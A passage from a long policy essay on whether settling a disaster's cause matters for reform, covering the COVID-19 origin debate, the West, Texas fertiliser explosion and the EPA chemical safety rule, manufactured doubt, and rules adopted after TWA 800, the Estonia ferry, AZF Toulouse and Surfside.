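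Proof of a leak should raise the second person's estimate more than sixfold, bringing it close to the first person's. If the second person would accept expensive rules at a risk of 10%, they should support the rules with that proof and oppose them without it. A reader made a similar reply on Astral Codex Ten. Many people have never thought about laboratory accidents, or assume that scientists are too careful to have them, and they would be right to change their minds a great deal.

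Alexander can answer that people who think leaks are very unlikely should demand strong evidence before believing that one happened. That's correct, and it explains why the present evidence has left so many people's views unchanged. But it makes finding the answer more valuable to them, since only strong evidence could persuade them.

The origin can also matter to someone who would act either way, because money is limited. Suppose a laboratory measure and a wildlife measure cost the same, each would remove a tenth of the risk it targets, and the risk from animals is 24% per decade. Alexander's imagined person should pay for the laboratory measure first if she estimates the laboratory risk at 28%, and the wildlife measure first if she estimates it at 20%. An animal origin for COVID-19 might also raise her estimate of the risk from animals, which would widen the difference. She still has good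 reason to pay for both if she can.

Chan makes this argument in a 2024 essay for the *New York Times*. She writes that a successful investigation could break a long deadlock over the safety of pathogen research and affect how governments spend billions of dollars on prevention. Relman argued in 2020 that knowing the origin would help people anticipate the next pandemic and discuss risky science more sensibly. Koblentz accepts part of this. He says investigators need to know what went wrong in an accident so that the laboratory and others like it can correct the fault. When American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and other pathogens in 2014 and 2015, investigators identified specific lapses and officials wrote new procedures to fix them. A government that knows only that laboratories sometimes leak can't tell whether to spend money on ventilation, training or protective suits.

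Accountability is a separate reason to investigate the origin. Chan thinks a credible inquiry would deter negligence by showing that people can be held responsible for a pandemic. Sachs, who chaired the medical journal *The Lancet*'s COVID-19 commission, and the pharmacologist Neil Harrison argued in 2022 that American universities, agencies and non-profits had relevant records that investigators could examine without China's help. Examining them might not identify the origin, but it could show who had proposed or approved dangerous work.

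Governments have held some organisations accountable without settling the origin of COVID-19. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth Alliance for five. It based the bans on failures to provide records, report results and supervise research properly, and did not have to show that either organisation had caused the pandemic. The bans are small penalties if either did cause it, but they give other grant holders a reason to keep better records.

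Alexander concedes that a proven leak would affect public support. He thinks a dramatic event can bring together people who already wanted a change, because each of them can then expect the others to act. His example is the #MeToo movement. Many people in Hollywood knew about sexual abuse long before the accusations against Harvey Weinstein, but those accusations convinced them that a campaign could succeed.

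A disputed event is less useful than a proven one for building support for a new rule. A senator who privately believes in a laboratory leak may still expect a fight over the origin if she proposes a rule in response, and may doubt that her colleagues will join her. But in an Economist/YouGov poll in March 2023, about two-thirds of Americans said that a laboratory leak had definitely or probably caused the pandemic. Public doubt therefore can't be the whole reason Congress passed no permanent law on research safety.

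### Other reasons for weak reform

China's response to SARS is a useful comparison because people broadly agreed on where that virus had come from. In 2003 China banned the trade in civets and other wild animals, but it lifted the ban on 54 species that August, months after the epidemic. In spring 2004 SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, which nobody seriously disputed, and the government issued new laboratory safety regulations that November. Agreement on the cause was followed by a lasting rule for laboratories but not for the wildlife trade, where more people stood to lose their income.

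Fatigue is part of the explanation in the United States. After the emergency ended in 2023, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lost data-collection powers it had held during the pandemic. Koblentz complained that this was already making it harder to track bird flu in dairy cows. Regardless of any disagreement about COVID-19, farmers were reluctant to test their herds because a positive result could stop them from moving or keeping their animals.

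The cost of prevention also falls unevenly. SAGO cites estimates that the pandemic cost the world $11–16 trillion. A measure that cut the chance of another such pandemic by one percentage point would be worth $110–160 billion worldwide. But a country that expected to bear 2% of the losses would gain only $2.2–3.2 billion, and might reasonably refuse to spend $5 billion on it. Governments have this incentive to let others pay whichever account of the origin they believe.

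Sovereignty makes this harder to fix. The Pandemic Agreement states that the WHO may not order countries to change their laws, close their borders or impose lockdowns, and fewer governments would have accepted it without that assurance. Koblentz said the 2024 amendments to the older International Health Regulations did not solve the problem of countries unwilling to report outbreaks. An international inspector with a right to enter laboratories and animal farms would be useful whether the virus came from a laboratory or from animals, but China has refused much less intrusive requests.

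Party conflict is harder to separate from the dispute because the two developed together in the United States. In December 2024 the Republican majority on the House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory had probably released the virus, while the Democrats' staff called both accounts plausible. The two sides disagreed less about the evidence than the public argument suggests. They disagreed more about whether Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious disease institute, and the scientists around him had misled the public. That disagreement would probably have continued even if China had produced an infected raccoon dog as evidence that the virus came from animals.

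## The West, Texas explosion and the use of doubt against a rule

Nobody has settled the origin of COVID-19, so we can't tell whether settling it would have changed the politics. The explosion at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, comes closer to testing whether an answer makes a difference. In 2013 investigators couldn't say what had started the fire there. Three years later a federal agency announced that it was arson. Industry groups and a new administration then used that finding to argue against a chemical safety rule, and a court had to consider whether the finding was a good reason to delay the rule.

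### The fire and the explosion

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out in the seed and fertiliser building of the West Fertilizer Company. About 20 minutes later, with volunteer firefighters at the scene, some 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser that can detonate in a fire. It is an oxidiser, like the contents of the drums in the invented warehouse. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016) says the explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 260. Twelve of the dead were first responders. According to The Texas Lawbook (2026), the blast damaged or destroyed more than 150 buildings and left a crater 93 feet wide. The buildings included a school, and The Texas Tribune (2016) reports the Board's view that hundreds would probably have died if the explosion had happened during lessons.

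On 16 May the state fire marshal, Chris Connealy, classified the cause of the fire as undetermined. Investigators had finished examining the scene and, according to Insurance Journal (2013), had ruled out causes including spontaneous ignition and the rekindling of an earlier fire. Merchant's *Findings inconclusive in Texas plant blast investigation* lists the remaining possible causes as a fault in one of the building's electrical systems, a battery-powered golf cart, and a criminal act.

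The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't make rules, left the same three possibilities open. It also identified problems that mattered whichever was right. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures, including by regulators, led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* mentions that the company stored combustible materials near the ammonium nitrate. The firefighters also didn't know that the fertiliser could explode. The board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) examines how contamination, heat and ventilation contributed to the explosion, a separate question from what lit the fire.

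The Board asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to strengthen their rules on ammonium nitrate (Occupational Health & Safety, *West Report Calls for OSHA, EPA Regulatory Changes*, 2016). The Houston Chronicle's *Dangers remain 3 years after West explosion* reported that people would probably never know the precise cause.

### Arson by elimination

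On 11 May 2016, less than four months after the Board's report, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that someone had set the fire deliberately. Its agents had conducted more than 400 interviews and run tests at the agency's fire laboratory in Maryland. They said they had eliminated every plausible accidental and natural cause, and that the tests had confirmed the only remaining explanation. They named no suspect and offered a reward of up to $50,000.

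Ruling out possible causes is a normal part of the method in NFPA 921, the American guide to fire investigation, but the remaining hypothesis needs evidence of its own. In the 2011 edition, the guide's committee rejected "negative corpus", the practice of ruling out every ignition source investigators can find and then declaring a cause without positive evidence for it. Investigators had mostly used it to classify fires as arson. The practice is unreliable because a fire can destroy the evidence of what started it, and investigators cannot rule out a cause they have not thought of.

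How sure an investigator can be of arson depends on how reliable the tests of the other causes are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any tests an investigator puts the chance of an electrical fault at 45%, the golf cart at 35%, arson at 15% and some cause not on the list at 5%. If the tests rule out the electrical fault and the cart with certainty, only 20 points of probability remain. Arson has 15 of them, so the investigator should now be 75% sure of it. If the tests would wrongly rule out a true cause one time in ten, the electrical fault keeps 4.5 points and the cart 3.5. Arson then has 15 points out of 28, or about 54%. That might be enough for an agency that names the most probable cause, but it is far from proof of a crime.

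The ATF would reply that its laboratory tests provided positive evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the tests could distinguish arson from an accidental fire. A test might show that a fire set by hand would have grown as witnesses described, but a fire that began in a golf cart at the same spot might have grown in much the same way. Traces of petrol or a confession would be more persuasive. The ATF published no such evidence, though it had reasons to withhold some while a criminal investigation was open.

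Facilities Management Advisor, a trade publication, reports that most of the parties involved accepted the ATF's finding but the Chemical Safety Board did not. The two federal agencies now disagreed about a cause that had previously been undetermined.

### The rule and the petition against it

The EPA's Risk Management Program dates from 1996 and covers about 12,500 sites that hold large amounts of listed chemicals. Site owners must assess the hazards, try to prevent releases and plan for emergencies. In August 2013 President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety in response to West and other accidents, and in March 2016 the EPA proposed changes to the programme. The agency issued the final rule on 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump took office.

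The campaign for the rule began before the explosion. In *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted that environmental groups, unions and health workers petitioned the EPA in July 2012 to make companies use safer technologies where feasible. The petitioners cited the danger of terrorist attacks as well as accidents.

The EPA required paper mills, oil refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse whether safer technologies were practicable, but not to adopt them. Sites that had an accident would have to hire independent auditors and look for the root causes of accidents and near misses. Companies would also have to coordinate with local emergency responders every year, hold exercises, give hazard information to anyone who asked, and hold a public meeting after an accident.

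Ammonium nitrate was not on the list of regulated chemicals, and the EPA didn't add it. The programme covered the depot in West only because the company also stored anhydrous ammonia, another fertiliser. Even so, Oil & Gas Journal's *EPA final rule amends chemical plant risk management requirements* reports that in December 2016 the EPA said the rule would help prevent accidents such as the one in West, which the ATF had been calling a crime for seven months.

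On 28 February 2017 a coalition of industry groups asked the EPA to reconsider the rule. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency must do so if someone raises an objection that is of "central relevance" to the rule and that they could not practicably have raised during the public comment period. Complaints about cost hardly met this test, because companies could have made them throughout that period. The arson finding met it much better, because the ATF had announced it two days before the comment period closed.

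Scott Pruitt, the new head of the EPA, granted the request in March. He argued that people had assumed the explosion was an accident, and that West was so prominent in the reasoning behind the rule that the ATF's finding was "of central relevance," the words the law required for reopening it. The finding could therefore help reopen the rule whether or not it was a good reason to change it.

The EPA first put the rule on hold for three months. In June, the EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) delayed it by another 20 months, to February 2019, so that the agency could reconsider it.

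### What the court decided

Eleven states and more than a dozen community and environmental groups sued, and the United Steelworkers union joined them. On 17 August 2018 the court struck down the delay.

The court's main reason concerned the limits of the EPA's power, not the explosion in West. When the EPA reconsiders a rule after an objection of this kind, Congress lets it suspend the rule for three months at most. The EPA argued that its general power to set effective dates allowed a longer delay. The judges answered that an agency can't use a general power to escape a specific limit, because the EPA could then ignore the three-month limit whenever it liked.

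The D.C. Circuit also held that the delay was "arbitrary and capricious" because the EPA had not explained why it couldn't reconsider the rule while the rule was in force, or why its own earlier conclusions about suitable deadlines were wrong. The arson finding about West didn't justify delaying the whole rule, because the EPA had also based the rule on many other accidents. These included a 2005 explosion at a BP refinery in Texas City that killed 15 workers, and fires and explosions at plants in Washington, California and Louisiana.

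The judges added that even if arson mattered to some of the prevention measures, it was irrelevant to the provisions on emergency response and public information. Twelve of the dead were responders, who would have needed to know what was in the building whatever caused the fire. The court ruled on the delay and did not decide whether the fire was arson. It assumed only for the sake of argument that the answer might affect the prevention measures. It also left the EPA free to amend or repeal parts of the rule if the agency followed the proper procedure and gave good reasons.

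The rule took effect on 21 September 2018, about 18 months late.

### How the EPA's reasons changed

The EPA had already proposed to rescind much of the rule in May 2018. Its *Risk Management Plan (RMP) Delay Rule Vacatur* lists the reasons it gave, including security, cost, consistency with OSHA's rules, and "any impacts" of the arson finding. The phrase "any impacts" is much weaker than "central relevance", since the agency was now asking the public what the finding's impacts might be.

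The EPA issued the final rule in December 2019. Its *Final Risk Management Program Reconsideration Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2019) still names the arson finding as something the agency had addressed, but the finding has a much smaller role in the rule itself, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019). There, the agency says it agreed to reconsider partly because of the finding, and it discusses the finding under security, where it stresses the need to balance public access to information against the safety of the sites. It bases its case for dropping the prevention measures on cost and accident data.

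The EPA estimated that the changes would save companies about $88 million a year, including $70 million from dropping the safer-technology analyses. Over ten years, at least 90% of the sites had reported no accidents, while fewer than 2% accounted for nearly half of all accidents. The agency concluded that it should pursue the worst performers instead of burdening every site. Insurance Journal (2019) quotes Andrew Wheeler, who had succeeded Pruitt, defending the rule on grounds of cost, security and better coordination with responders.

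The agency also wrote that West and other incidents had shown the need for better emergency response. It loosened but kept the duties to coordinate with local responders and hold exercises. So it accepted, as the court had held a year earlier, that West was a reason for emergency measures even if an arsonist was responsible.

In March 2024, under President Biden, the EPA restored most of what it had rescinded and went further, requiring some refineries and chemical plants to adopt at least one safer measure as well as study the options. Most of the new duties were to begin in May 2027. On 12 March 2025, under Trump again, the agency announced that it was reconsidering the rule, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*.

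The EPA released the resulting proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), on 24 February 2026. It would require a safer-technology analysis only for new processes, and nobody would have to adopt the results. The agency would either abolish the independent audits or limit them to sites with two accidents in five years. Its general reasons for the changes are cost, overlap with OSHA's rules, security, and a lack of data showing that the measures prevent accidents. Neither the proposal's statement of purpose nor its history of the rule mentions the ATF's finding. The EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), a summary for the public, lists similar aims and adds economic growth.

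The EPA estimates that adopting safer measures would cost companies about $169 million a year. Accidents at the affected sites caused an average of $278 million a year in damage that the agency could put a price on. The requirement would have to prevent about 60% of that damage to pay for itself, and the agency knows of no data suggesting that it would. Supporters can reply that the damage figure leaves out some kinds of harm. The new cost argument does not depend on what started the fire in West.

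The EPA extended the comment deadline from 10 April to 11 May (EPA, 2026). Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the plan as a proposal on 7 August. The 2024 requirements stand until the agency issues a final rule.

### Manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is doubt that an interested party creates or exaggerates to avoid regulation or blame. The standard example is a 1969 memo in which an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Five years earlier, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The company could protect its sales without disproving that conclusion, for as long as enough people thought the question was open.

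In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace the same approach through later disputes about acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change, in which a few of the same scientists kept reappearing. David Michaels, an epidemiologist, describes the business side in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008). Companies hire consultants to reanalyse unwelcome studies until the results look shaky, and then argue that regulators should wait for better ones. Since scientists can nearly always do another study, a regulator who accepts that argument may wait indefinitely. (Michaels was not a bystander to the dispute over West. He ran OSHA from 2009 to 2017.)

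A company can manufacture doubt by exaggerating a real uncertainty or applying it to a question it doesn't affect, which makes manufactured doubt hard to tell from honest doubt. It helps to ask who raised the doubt, what they stood to gain, and whether they raised it when the evidence appeared or only when a rule threatened them. It also helps to ask whether the doubt bears on the particular provision under attack, and whether the opposition continues after the doubt has been answered. The tobacco companies do badly on all of these questions. They had sales to protect, they grew more insistent as the evidence against them accumulated, and they kept fighting restrictions long after the science was settled.

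### Who raised the doubt about West, and when

The ATF had no stake in the EPA's rule, so industry can't fairly be accused of creating the arson finding. The ATF also claimed to know the cause, rather than raising doubt about it. The industry coalition and Pruitt questioned whether West was still a reason for the rule. Unlike the ATF, they had something to gain, since the coalition's members would have had to pay for the measures and the administration he served in had promised to cut regulation.

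The petition came nine months after the ATF's announcement, but this timing doesn't count heavily against the petitioners, because nobody could petition against a final rule before the EPA had issued one. Their main objection is more telling, because it predates the explosion by 18 years and so can't have come from a finding about its cause. In 1995, when the EPA first asked for comments on requiring safer technologies, it concluded that such costly analyses probably belonged in the design of new processes. Industry commenters had told it that companies often did them at that stage anyway. The 2026 proposal returns to that position and cites the 1995 statement.

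### Whether arson bears on each provision

The arson finding matters to some parts of the 2017 rule more than others.

| Provision in the 2017 rule | Would it have helped in West? | Does arson weaken the case for it? | What the EPA did in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-technology analysis | No, because it didn't apply to fertiliser depots | Hardly, since the case rested on other accidents | Rescinded it |
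| Independent audits | Only if an earlier accident or known hazard had triggered one | A little | Rescinded them |
| Root-cause investigations | Only if there had been an earlier accident or near miss | A little | Rescinded them |
| Coordination with responders | Possibly, because they could have asked about the ammonium nitrate | No | Kept it, but narrowed what companies must share |
| Hazard information for the public | Not directly, because it covered only listed chemicals | Perhaps, if criminals could use the information | Rescinded it |

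The safer-technology analysis accounted for four-fifths of the savings in 2019, so industry had more reason to fight it than any other provision. It was also the provision with the least connection to West. The owner of a depot that stores and sells fertiliser would not have had to do the analysis, because a depot is neither a refinery nor a chemical manufacturer. Evidence that an arsonist burned down the depot therefore has almost no bearing on whether refineries should do the analysis.

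Arson might strengthen the case for safer technology. A plant that keeps less of a dangerous chemical on site is a less rewarding target, as the 2012 petitioners had argued about terrorists. The Clean Air Act also doesn't clearly exclude arson from its definition of an accidental release, which is an "unanticipated emission", because companies don't normally anticipate arson.

The court was probably too quick to call arson irrelevant to public information. If someone burned down the depot on purpose, it is reasonable to worry about who can find out what such places hold. In 2000 the US Department of Justice warned that collecting scattered public data about chemical sites in one place could help criminals choose targets. But in 2024 the EPA cited two studies which found that publishing such information had not contributed to deliberate attacks. Nobody has identified an arsonist in West, so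 it is unknown whether one looked anything up. When the EPA delayed the rule in 2017, it conceded that it had not concluded the rule would increase the risk.

### Whether opposition continued after an answer

The court answered the argument about arson in August 2018. The EPA went ahead with its rollback 15 months later, relying mainly on cost and accident data. In 2026 it made much the same case, sometimes in nearly the same words, but did not include the arson finding among its general reasons. If the ATF had announced in 2016 that a golf cart started the fire, instead of arson, the safer-technology analyses would still have cost $70 million a year, and the companies would still have objected to paying for them.

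This suggests that the dispute over the cause did not turn the EPA against the rule, but it doesn't prove bad faith. People with several honest reasons for opposing a rule will still oppose it when one of those reasons fails. The tobacco companies' opposition is damning because their other reasons were so poor, whereas the other reasons here deserve an answer. The accident figures show that a few sites cause much of the trouble, and the EPA had admitted in 2016 that it couldn't say how much damage its changes would prevent.

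The accident data don't prove the agency right either. In 2019 it argued that places with safer-technology rules, such as New Jersey, had no fewer accidents than the rest of the country. In 2022 it judged that New Jersey's relevant industries had too few accidents, between none and two a year, to support any conclusion. When accidents are that rare, the figures can look the same for years whether or not a rule works. An agency that demands proof from such figures before acting may never get it. Michaels warns about this situation, although here the uncertainty is real.

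### The best case for the EPA and industry

A defender of the petition could say that the rule's supporters had used West first. Obama's order followed the explosion, the EPA cited the explosion prominently to justify the rule, and officials were still promising in December 2016 that the rule would help prevent such accidents. If an agency uses a disaster to win support for a rule, its opponents may fairly point out that another agency thinks the disaster was a crime. The supporters do badly on some of the same tests. They too had wanted the rule before the explosion, and most of them would still have wanted it whatever the ATF found. They also promoted the rule by citing a disaster that its most expensive provision could not have prevented.

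That is a fair criticism of how the EPA presented the rule. It justified asking for public comments on the arson finding, but not the agency's use of that finding in 2017 to help hold back every provision, including those meant to keep firefighters alive. The finding was made in good faith, but the EPA and the coalition exaggerated its importance. Their exaggeration fits the second half of the definition of manufactured doubt, though it is a milder case than tobacco.

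The exaggeration had fairly little effect by itself. Companies should have started coordinating with local responders under the new rule on 14 March 2018, and the court's decision took effect about six months later. The audits and safer-technology analyses weren't due until March 2021, and the EPA rescinded those requirements for other reasons before the delay had affected them. The finding may have mattered more by giving Pruitt grounds to reopen the rule in his first weeks. But, as the court acknowledged, he could have proposed to repeal it without a petition. He would only have lost the three-month suspension.

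The dispute also can't explain the most obvious gap in the rule, the omission of ammonium nitrate. The Chemical Safety Board asked for tighter regulation of the chemical in January 2016, but the EPA left it off its list in the proposal it published that March, two months before the ATF announced that the fire was arson. The EPA left it off again in 2024, under an administration that wanted stricter rules.

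## Reforms adopted without an agreed cause

The court that restored the chemical safety rule adopted after West pointed out that firefighters needed to know what was in the building, whatever had started the fire. Reformers have used similar reasoning after other disasters to win new rules while people still disagreed about the cause. These rules were of four kinds. Some removed a condition that the main accounts of the disaster shared, some limited the harm once things had gone wrong, some required owners or manufacturers to gather information about dangers, and some regulated every suspected cause at once so that nobody had to decide which was responsible.

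These reforms test the broad assumption that a disaster leads to a new rule only once people agree on its cause. They can't refute the numbered argument, which was only about specific fixes.

### The fuel vapour in TWA 800

On 17 July 1996 a TWA Boeing 747 exploded about 12 minutes after leaving New York for Paris and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators found that fuel vapour had exploded in the centre tank, between the wings, but they never established what ignited it.

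Other explanations circulated from the start. The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) records that many people saw or heard the explosion, and that about a third of them described a streak of light rising towards the fireball. Some people concluded that a missile had hit the aircraft, and others suspected a bomb. The FBI did not rule out terrorism until 18 November 1997, according to Plane & Pilot's *What Caused TWA Flight 800 To Explode Mid-Air?*

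The NTSB had made its main recommendation 11 months earlier, in December 1996, when it asked the FAA to stop airliners from flying with explosive vapour in their tanks. One way to do this is inerting, which means adding nitrogen to the space above the fuel until there is too little oxygen for the vapour to burn. The NTSB also suggested quicker steps, such as loading cool fuel into a nearly empty tank before departure.

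The investigators could recommend this because a tank explosion needs both a flammable mixture and something to ignite it, and they understood the mixture much better. On a 747, the air-conditioning equipment sits under the centre tank and warms it. Flight 800's tank was almost empty, and the aircraft had left the gate an hour late on a summer evening. The NTSB later estimated that the vapour was between 38 and 53°C when it exploded and could have ignited at 36°C.

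The FAA and the manufacturers had always assumed that tanks might contain flammable vapour, and had relied on keeping sparks out. This approach had already failed in 1990, when the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines 737 exploded on the ground in Manila. Investigators couldn't identify the ignition source there either. The NTSB asked the FAA to order inspections of the wiring to the fuel-level switches, inspections of other wiring in the wings, and a test for faulty switches. The FAA declined all three requests. The numbered argument would predict this, because the requests were for specific fixes for a suspected spark. But the FAA's stated objection to the wing inspections was that Boeing already recommended routine ones, not that the cause was uncertain.

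When the NTSB finished its report on TWA 800 in August 2000, it had some evidence about the source of the spark. Background electrical noise on the captain's channel of the cockpit recording had dropped out twice in the last second. The captain had remarked on a "crazy" fuel-flow reading about two and a half minutes before the explosion. The centre tank's gauge had stopped at 640 pounds, though the refueller had recorded 300, and tests showed that stray power could shift the reading by several hundred pounds. The NTSB concluded that the most likely source of the spark was a short circuit outside the tank that sent excess voltage into it through the gauge's wiring.

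It could not prove this. Salvage crews had recovered only about four feet of the gauge wiring from inside the tank, and fire had probably destroyed any marks left by a spark. Two laboratories tried to locate the point of ignition with computer models, but their results were too uncertain to use. Robb (2000) reported in *TWA 800 should focus industry on fuel tank, aging aircraft issues* that investigators might never determine an exact cause, but that the NTSB's chairman said they had found no evidence of a bomb or missile. The NTSB attributed the streak of light to burning fuel from the aircraft after the explosion. In 2013 a group that included retired investigators petitioned the NTSB to reopen the case, but it refused the following year.

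### Why the vapour rule took 12 years

The FAA first tried to keep sparks out of fuel tanks more thoroughly. *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction, and Maintenance* (2001) required manufacturers to show that their tank designs ruled out ignition sources. The rule covered every source that manufacturers could identify, so the FAA didn't need to know what had ignited the vapour in TWA 800. Airlines had until December 2004 to adopt maintenance programmes for the tanks, but *Fuel Tank Safety Compliance Extension (Final Rule) and Aging Airplane Program Update* (2004) gave them four more years.

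The NTSB had already warned against relying too much on manufacturers' analyses. During the investigation it asked Boeing for a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures to estimate the probability of an explosion. NASA specialists who reviewed the result thought many of the probabilities were too low and wrote that the figures could not "stand up to peer review". Boeing presented its data in two formats, one showing an acceptable risk and the other an unacceptable one. Boeing replied that it had prepared the analysis only for the investigation, without the review that certification would involve.

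In July 2008, the FAA finally addressed the flammable vapour with *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes*, which limits how much of the time the riskiest tanks can contain it or requires a system that stops ignited vapour from causing an explosion. The rule applied to about 2,700 aircraft already flying in the United States and about 2,300 that manufacturers had yet to deliver. Existing aircraft could not carry passengers after 2016 without the protection, though airlines got an extra year if they agreed to cool parked aircraft with air from ground equipment.

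By then the FAA had more evidence that nobody could find every possible source of ignition. After the manufacturers finished their reviews, it learned that a badly fitted screw could fall into the windings of a fuel pump on the Airbus A320. A Boeing 777 had flown for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where the brakes can get hot enough to ignite fuel. In May 2006 a Boeing 727's wing tank exploded on the ground in Bangalore, although mechanics had fitted sleeves to stop the fuel-pump wires from arcing. Early evidence suggested that the sleeves had worn out prematurely and made the aircraft less safe.

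The FAA also compared TWA 800 with three other explosions. Investigators had not found the ignition source in two of them, the Philippine Airlines explosion and one on a Thai Airways 737 in Bangkok in 2001. In the third, on Avianca 203 in Colombia in 1989, a terrorist's bomb had punctured the centre tank and ignited the vapour, but the bomb alone would not have destroyed the aircraft's structure. The FAA concluded that a system for controlling the vapour would have prevented all four explosions.

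Controlling the vapour therefore made sense whether a short circuit or a small bomb had brought down TWA 800. It would have been useless against a missile or a large bomb that broke the aircraft apart by itself. Someone who believed the missile theory could consistently say that inerting would not have saved flight 800, but would still have had to explain why the other three explosions didn't justify inerting.

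The 12-year delay had more to do with cost than with doubt about TWA 800. The FAA and industry spent seven years on research before the agency proposed the rule in November 2005. That research produced inerting systems that the FAA described as vastly cheaper than it had expected. Meanwhile, the NTSB kept pressing for the measure, which it had included on its list of most wanted improvements since 2002, according to AviationPros' *NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*.

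Airlines and Airbus then argued that the 2001 rule had already solved most of the problem. The FAA projected that, without action, tank explosions would destroy four more American airliners in 35 years. The vapour rule's value depended on how many of those explosions the 2001 rule and related orders would already prevent.

| Share prevented by removing ignition sources | Explosions left for the vapour rule to prevent |
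|---|---|
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% (the FAA's estimate) | 2 |
| 75% | 1 |
| 90% (the airlines' estimate) | 0.4 |

The airlines' figure of 90% gave the vapour rule a fifth of the benefit that the FAA's figure did, and the airlines said this would not justify the cost. The FAA kept its estimate because the airlines' trade association had supplied no data to support 90% and because new ignition sources kept appearing. The argument about causes before the vapour rule was therefore about what would cause future explosions.

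The failure to identify the source of the spark may even have helped the rule. If investigators had found one chafed wire in the wreckage, the FAA could have ordered airlines to replace that wire on every 747, and the airlines could then have said that the problem was over. That was harder to claim when nobody knew the source.

### Surviving water and living near factories

Other reformers have accepted that accidents may happen and tried to reduce the number of people killed. The ferry *Estonia* sank in a Baltic storm on 28 September 1994, and 852 people died. It was a "ro-ro" ship, with a long open deck for vehicles to roll on and off. A commission from Estonia, Finland and Sweden concluded in December 1997 that waves had torn off the visor at the bow and pulled open the ramp behind it. The shipyard that built the ferry blamed poor maintenance rather than the design, and others have suspected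 an explosion or a collision. The three countries reopened the question after a film crew found a hole in the hull, and in 2023 investigators reported no sign of an explosion or a collision.

All these accounts involve water getting into the ship. When a ship leans, water on a wide, undivided deck runs to the lower side and makes it lean further. The European Commission (2002) called this build-up one of the main dangers for such ferries and said the international standard allowed for it only in moderate seas with waves of about 1.5 metres. In February 1996 eight northern European governments concluded the Stockholm Agreement, which required ferries to be able to survive with water on the vehicle deck in waves of up to 4 metres. It entered into force on 1 April 1997, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (*Agreement concerning specific stability requirements for ro-ro passenger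 ships*), eight months before the investigating commission's final report.

The governments had some idea of the cause, because the commission had already blamed the visor in a partial report in 1995. They did not need to decide whether the shipyard or the operator was responsible for its failure. They also did not need to persuade the rest of the world, because a conference of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations' shipping agency, had allowed countries in 1995 to make regional agreements where local conditions called for a stricter standard. The European Union extended the Stockholm rules to all its members in 2003.

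The standard might not have saved the *Estonia*. It covers ferries with a damaged hull and a limited amount of water on deck, but according to the commission, the *Estonia*'s bow was open and the sea kept pouring in. A more stable ferry might still have sunk, but more slowly, which could have given more passengers time to escape.

On 21 September 2001 a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing about 30 people and injuring thousands. Many people suspected terrorism because the explosion came ten days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Others suggested that there had been an electrical fault, or that workers had accidentally mixed the ammonium nitrate with a chlorine compound.

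One week after the AZF explosion, the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced plans to control building around dangerous factories. Parliament passed the law on 30 July 2003. Under it, officials draw up a plan for the area around each high-risk site, and can forbid new buildings there or set standards for their construction. Michel writes in *Cinq ans après AZF, qu'a changé la loi sur les risques* that the law also strengthened operators' duty to reduce danger at the source. Michel was the environment ministry's director of risk prevention, so he was describing his own department's policy.

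The official investigation did not finish until May 2006, according to the encyclopedia article *Toulouse chemical factory explosion*. The investigation supported the theory of a chemical accident involving the chlorine compound. The dispute over the factory's guilt continued in court until 2019. Les Bons Caractères' *La catastophe AZF*, a partisan account hostile to the factory's owner, Total, accuses the company's managers of continuing to cast doubt on the official explanation without offering another.

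The dispute over the cause did not affect the case for keeping homes away from the factory, since thick walls, strong windows or an extra kilometre of distance protect residents whether an explosion is an accident or an attack. The law was much easier to pass than to carry out. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 32206*, the deputy Yves Cochet reminded the government that officials had five years to approve the plans. They missed that deadline at most sites, partly because the state, the companies and local councils had to work out who would pay to strengthen or buy existing houses.

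### Inspecting buildings after Surfside

Part of Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey block of flats in Surfside, Florida, collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. Engineers considered corrosion, ground movement, faults in the original design and later changes to the pool deck as possible causes. Florida passed a new safety law 11 months after the collapse. *Senate Bill 4-D And The Champlain Towers South Disaster* (Schwartz and Koushel, 2022) noted in October 2022 that the cause was still under investigation. In September 2023 federal investigators were still ruling out possible causes and reported no evidence of a sinkhole, according to BD+C's *Florida legislature passes bill requiring stricter condominium inspection*.

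Florida's legislators required engineers or architects to inspect residential blocks of three or more storeys. The International Code Council's *Florida Legislature Passes Bill Requiring Stricter Inspections for Condominiums* (2022) reports that the first inspection is due at 30 years, or 25 for buildings within three miles of the coast, and then every ten years. If the inspector finds signs of serious deterioration, a second, more thorough inspection follows. An early analysis of past reports suggested that about 12% of buildings would need one. Owners' associations also had to study the cost of future structural repairs and save for them.

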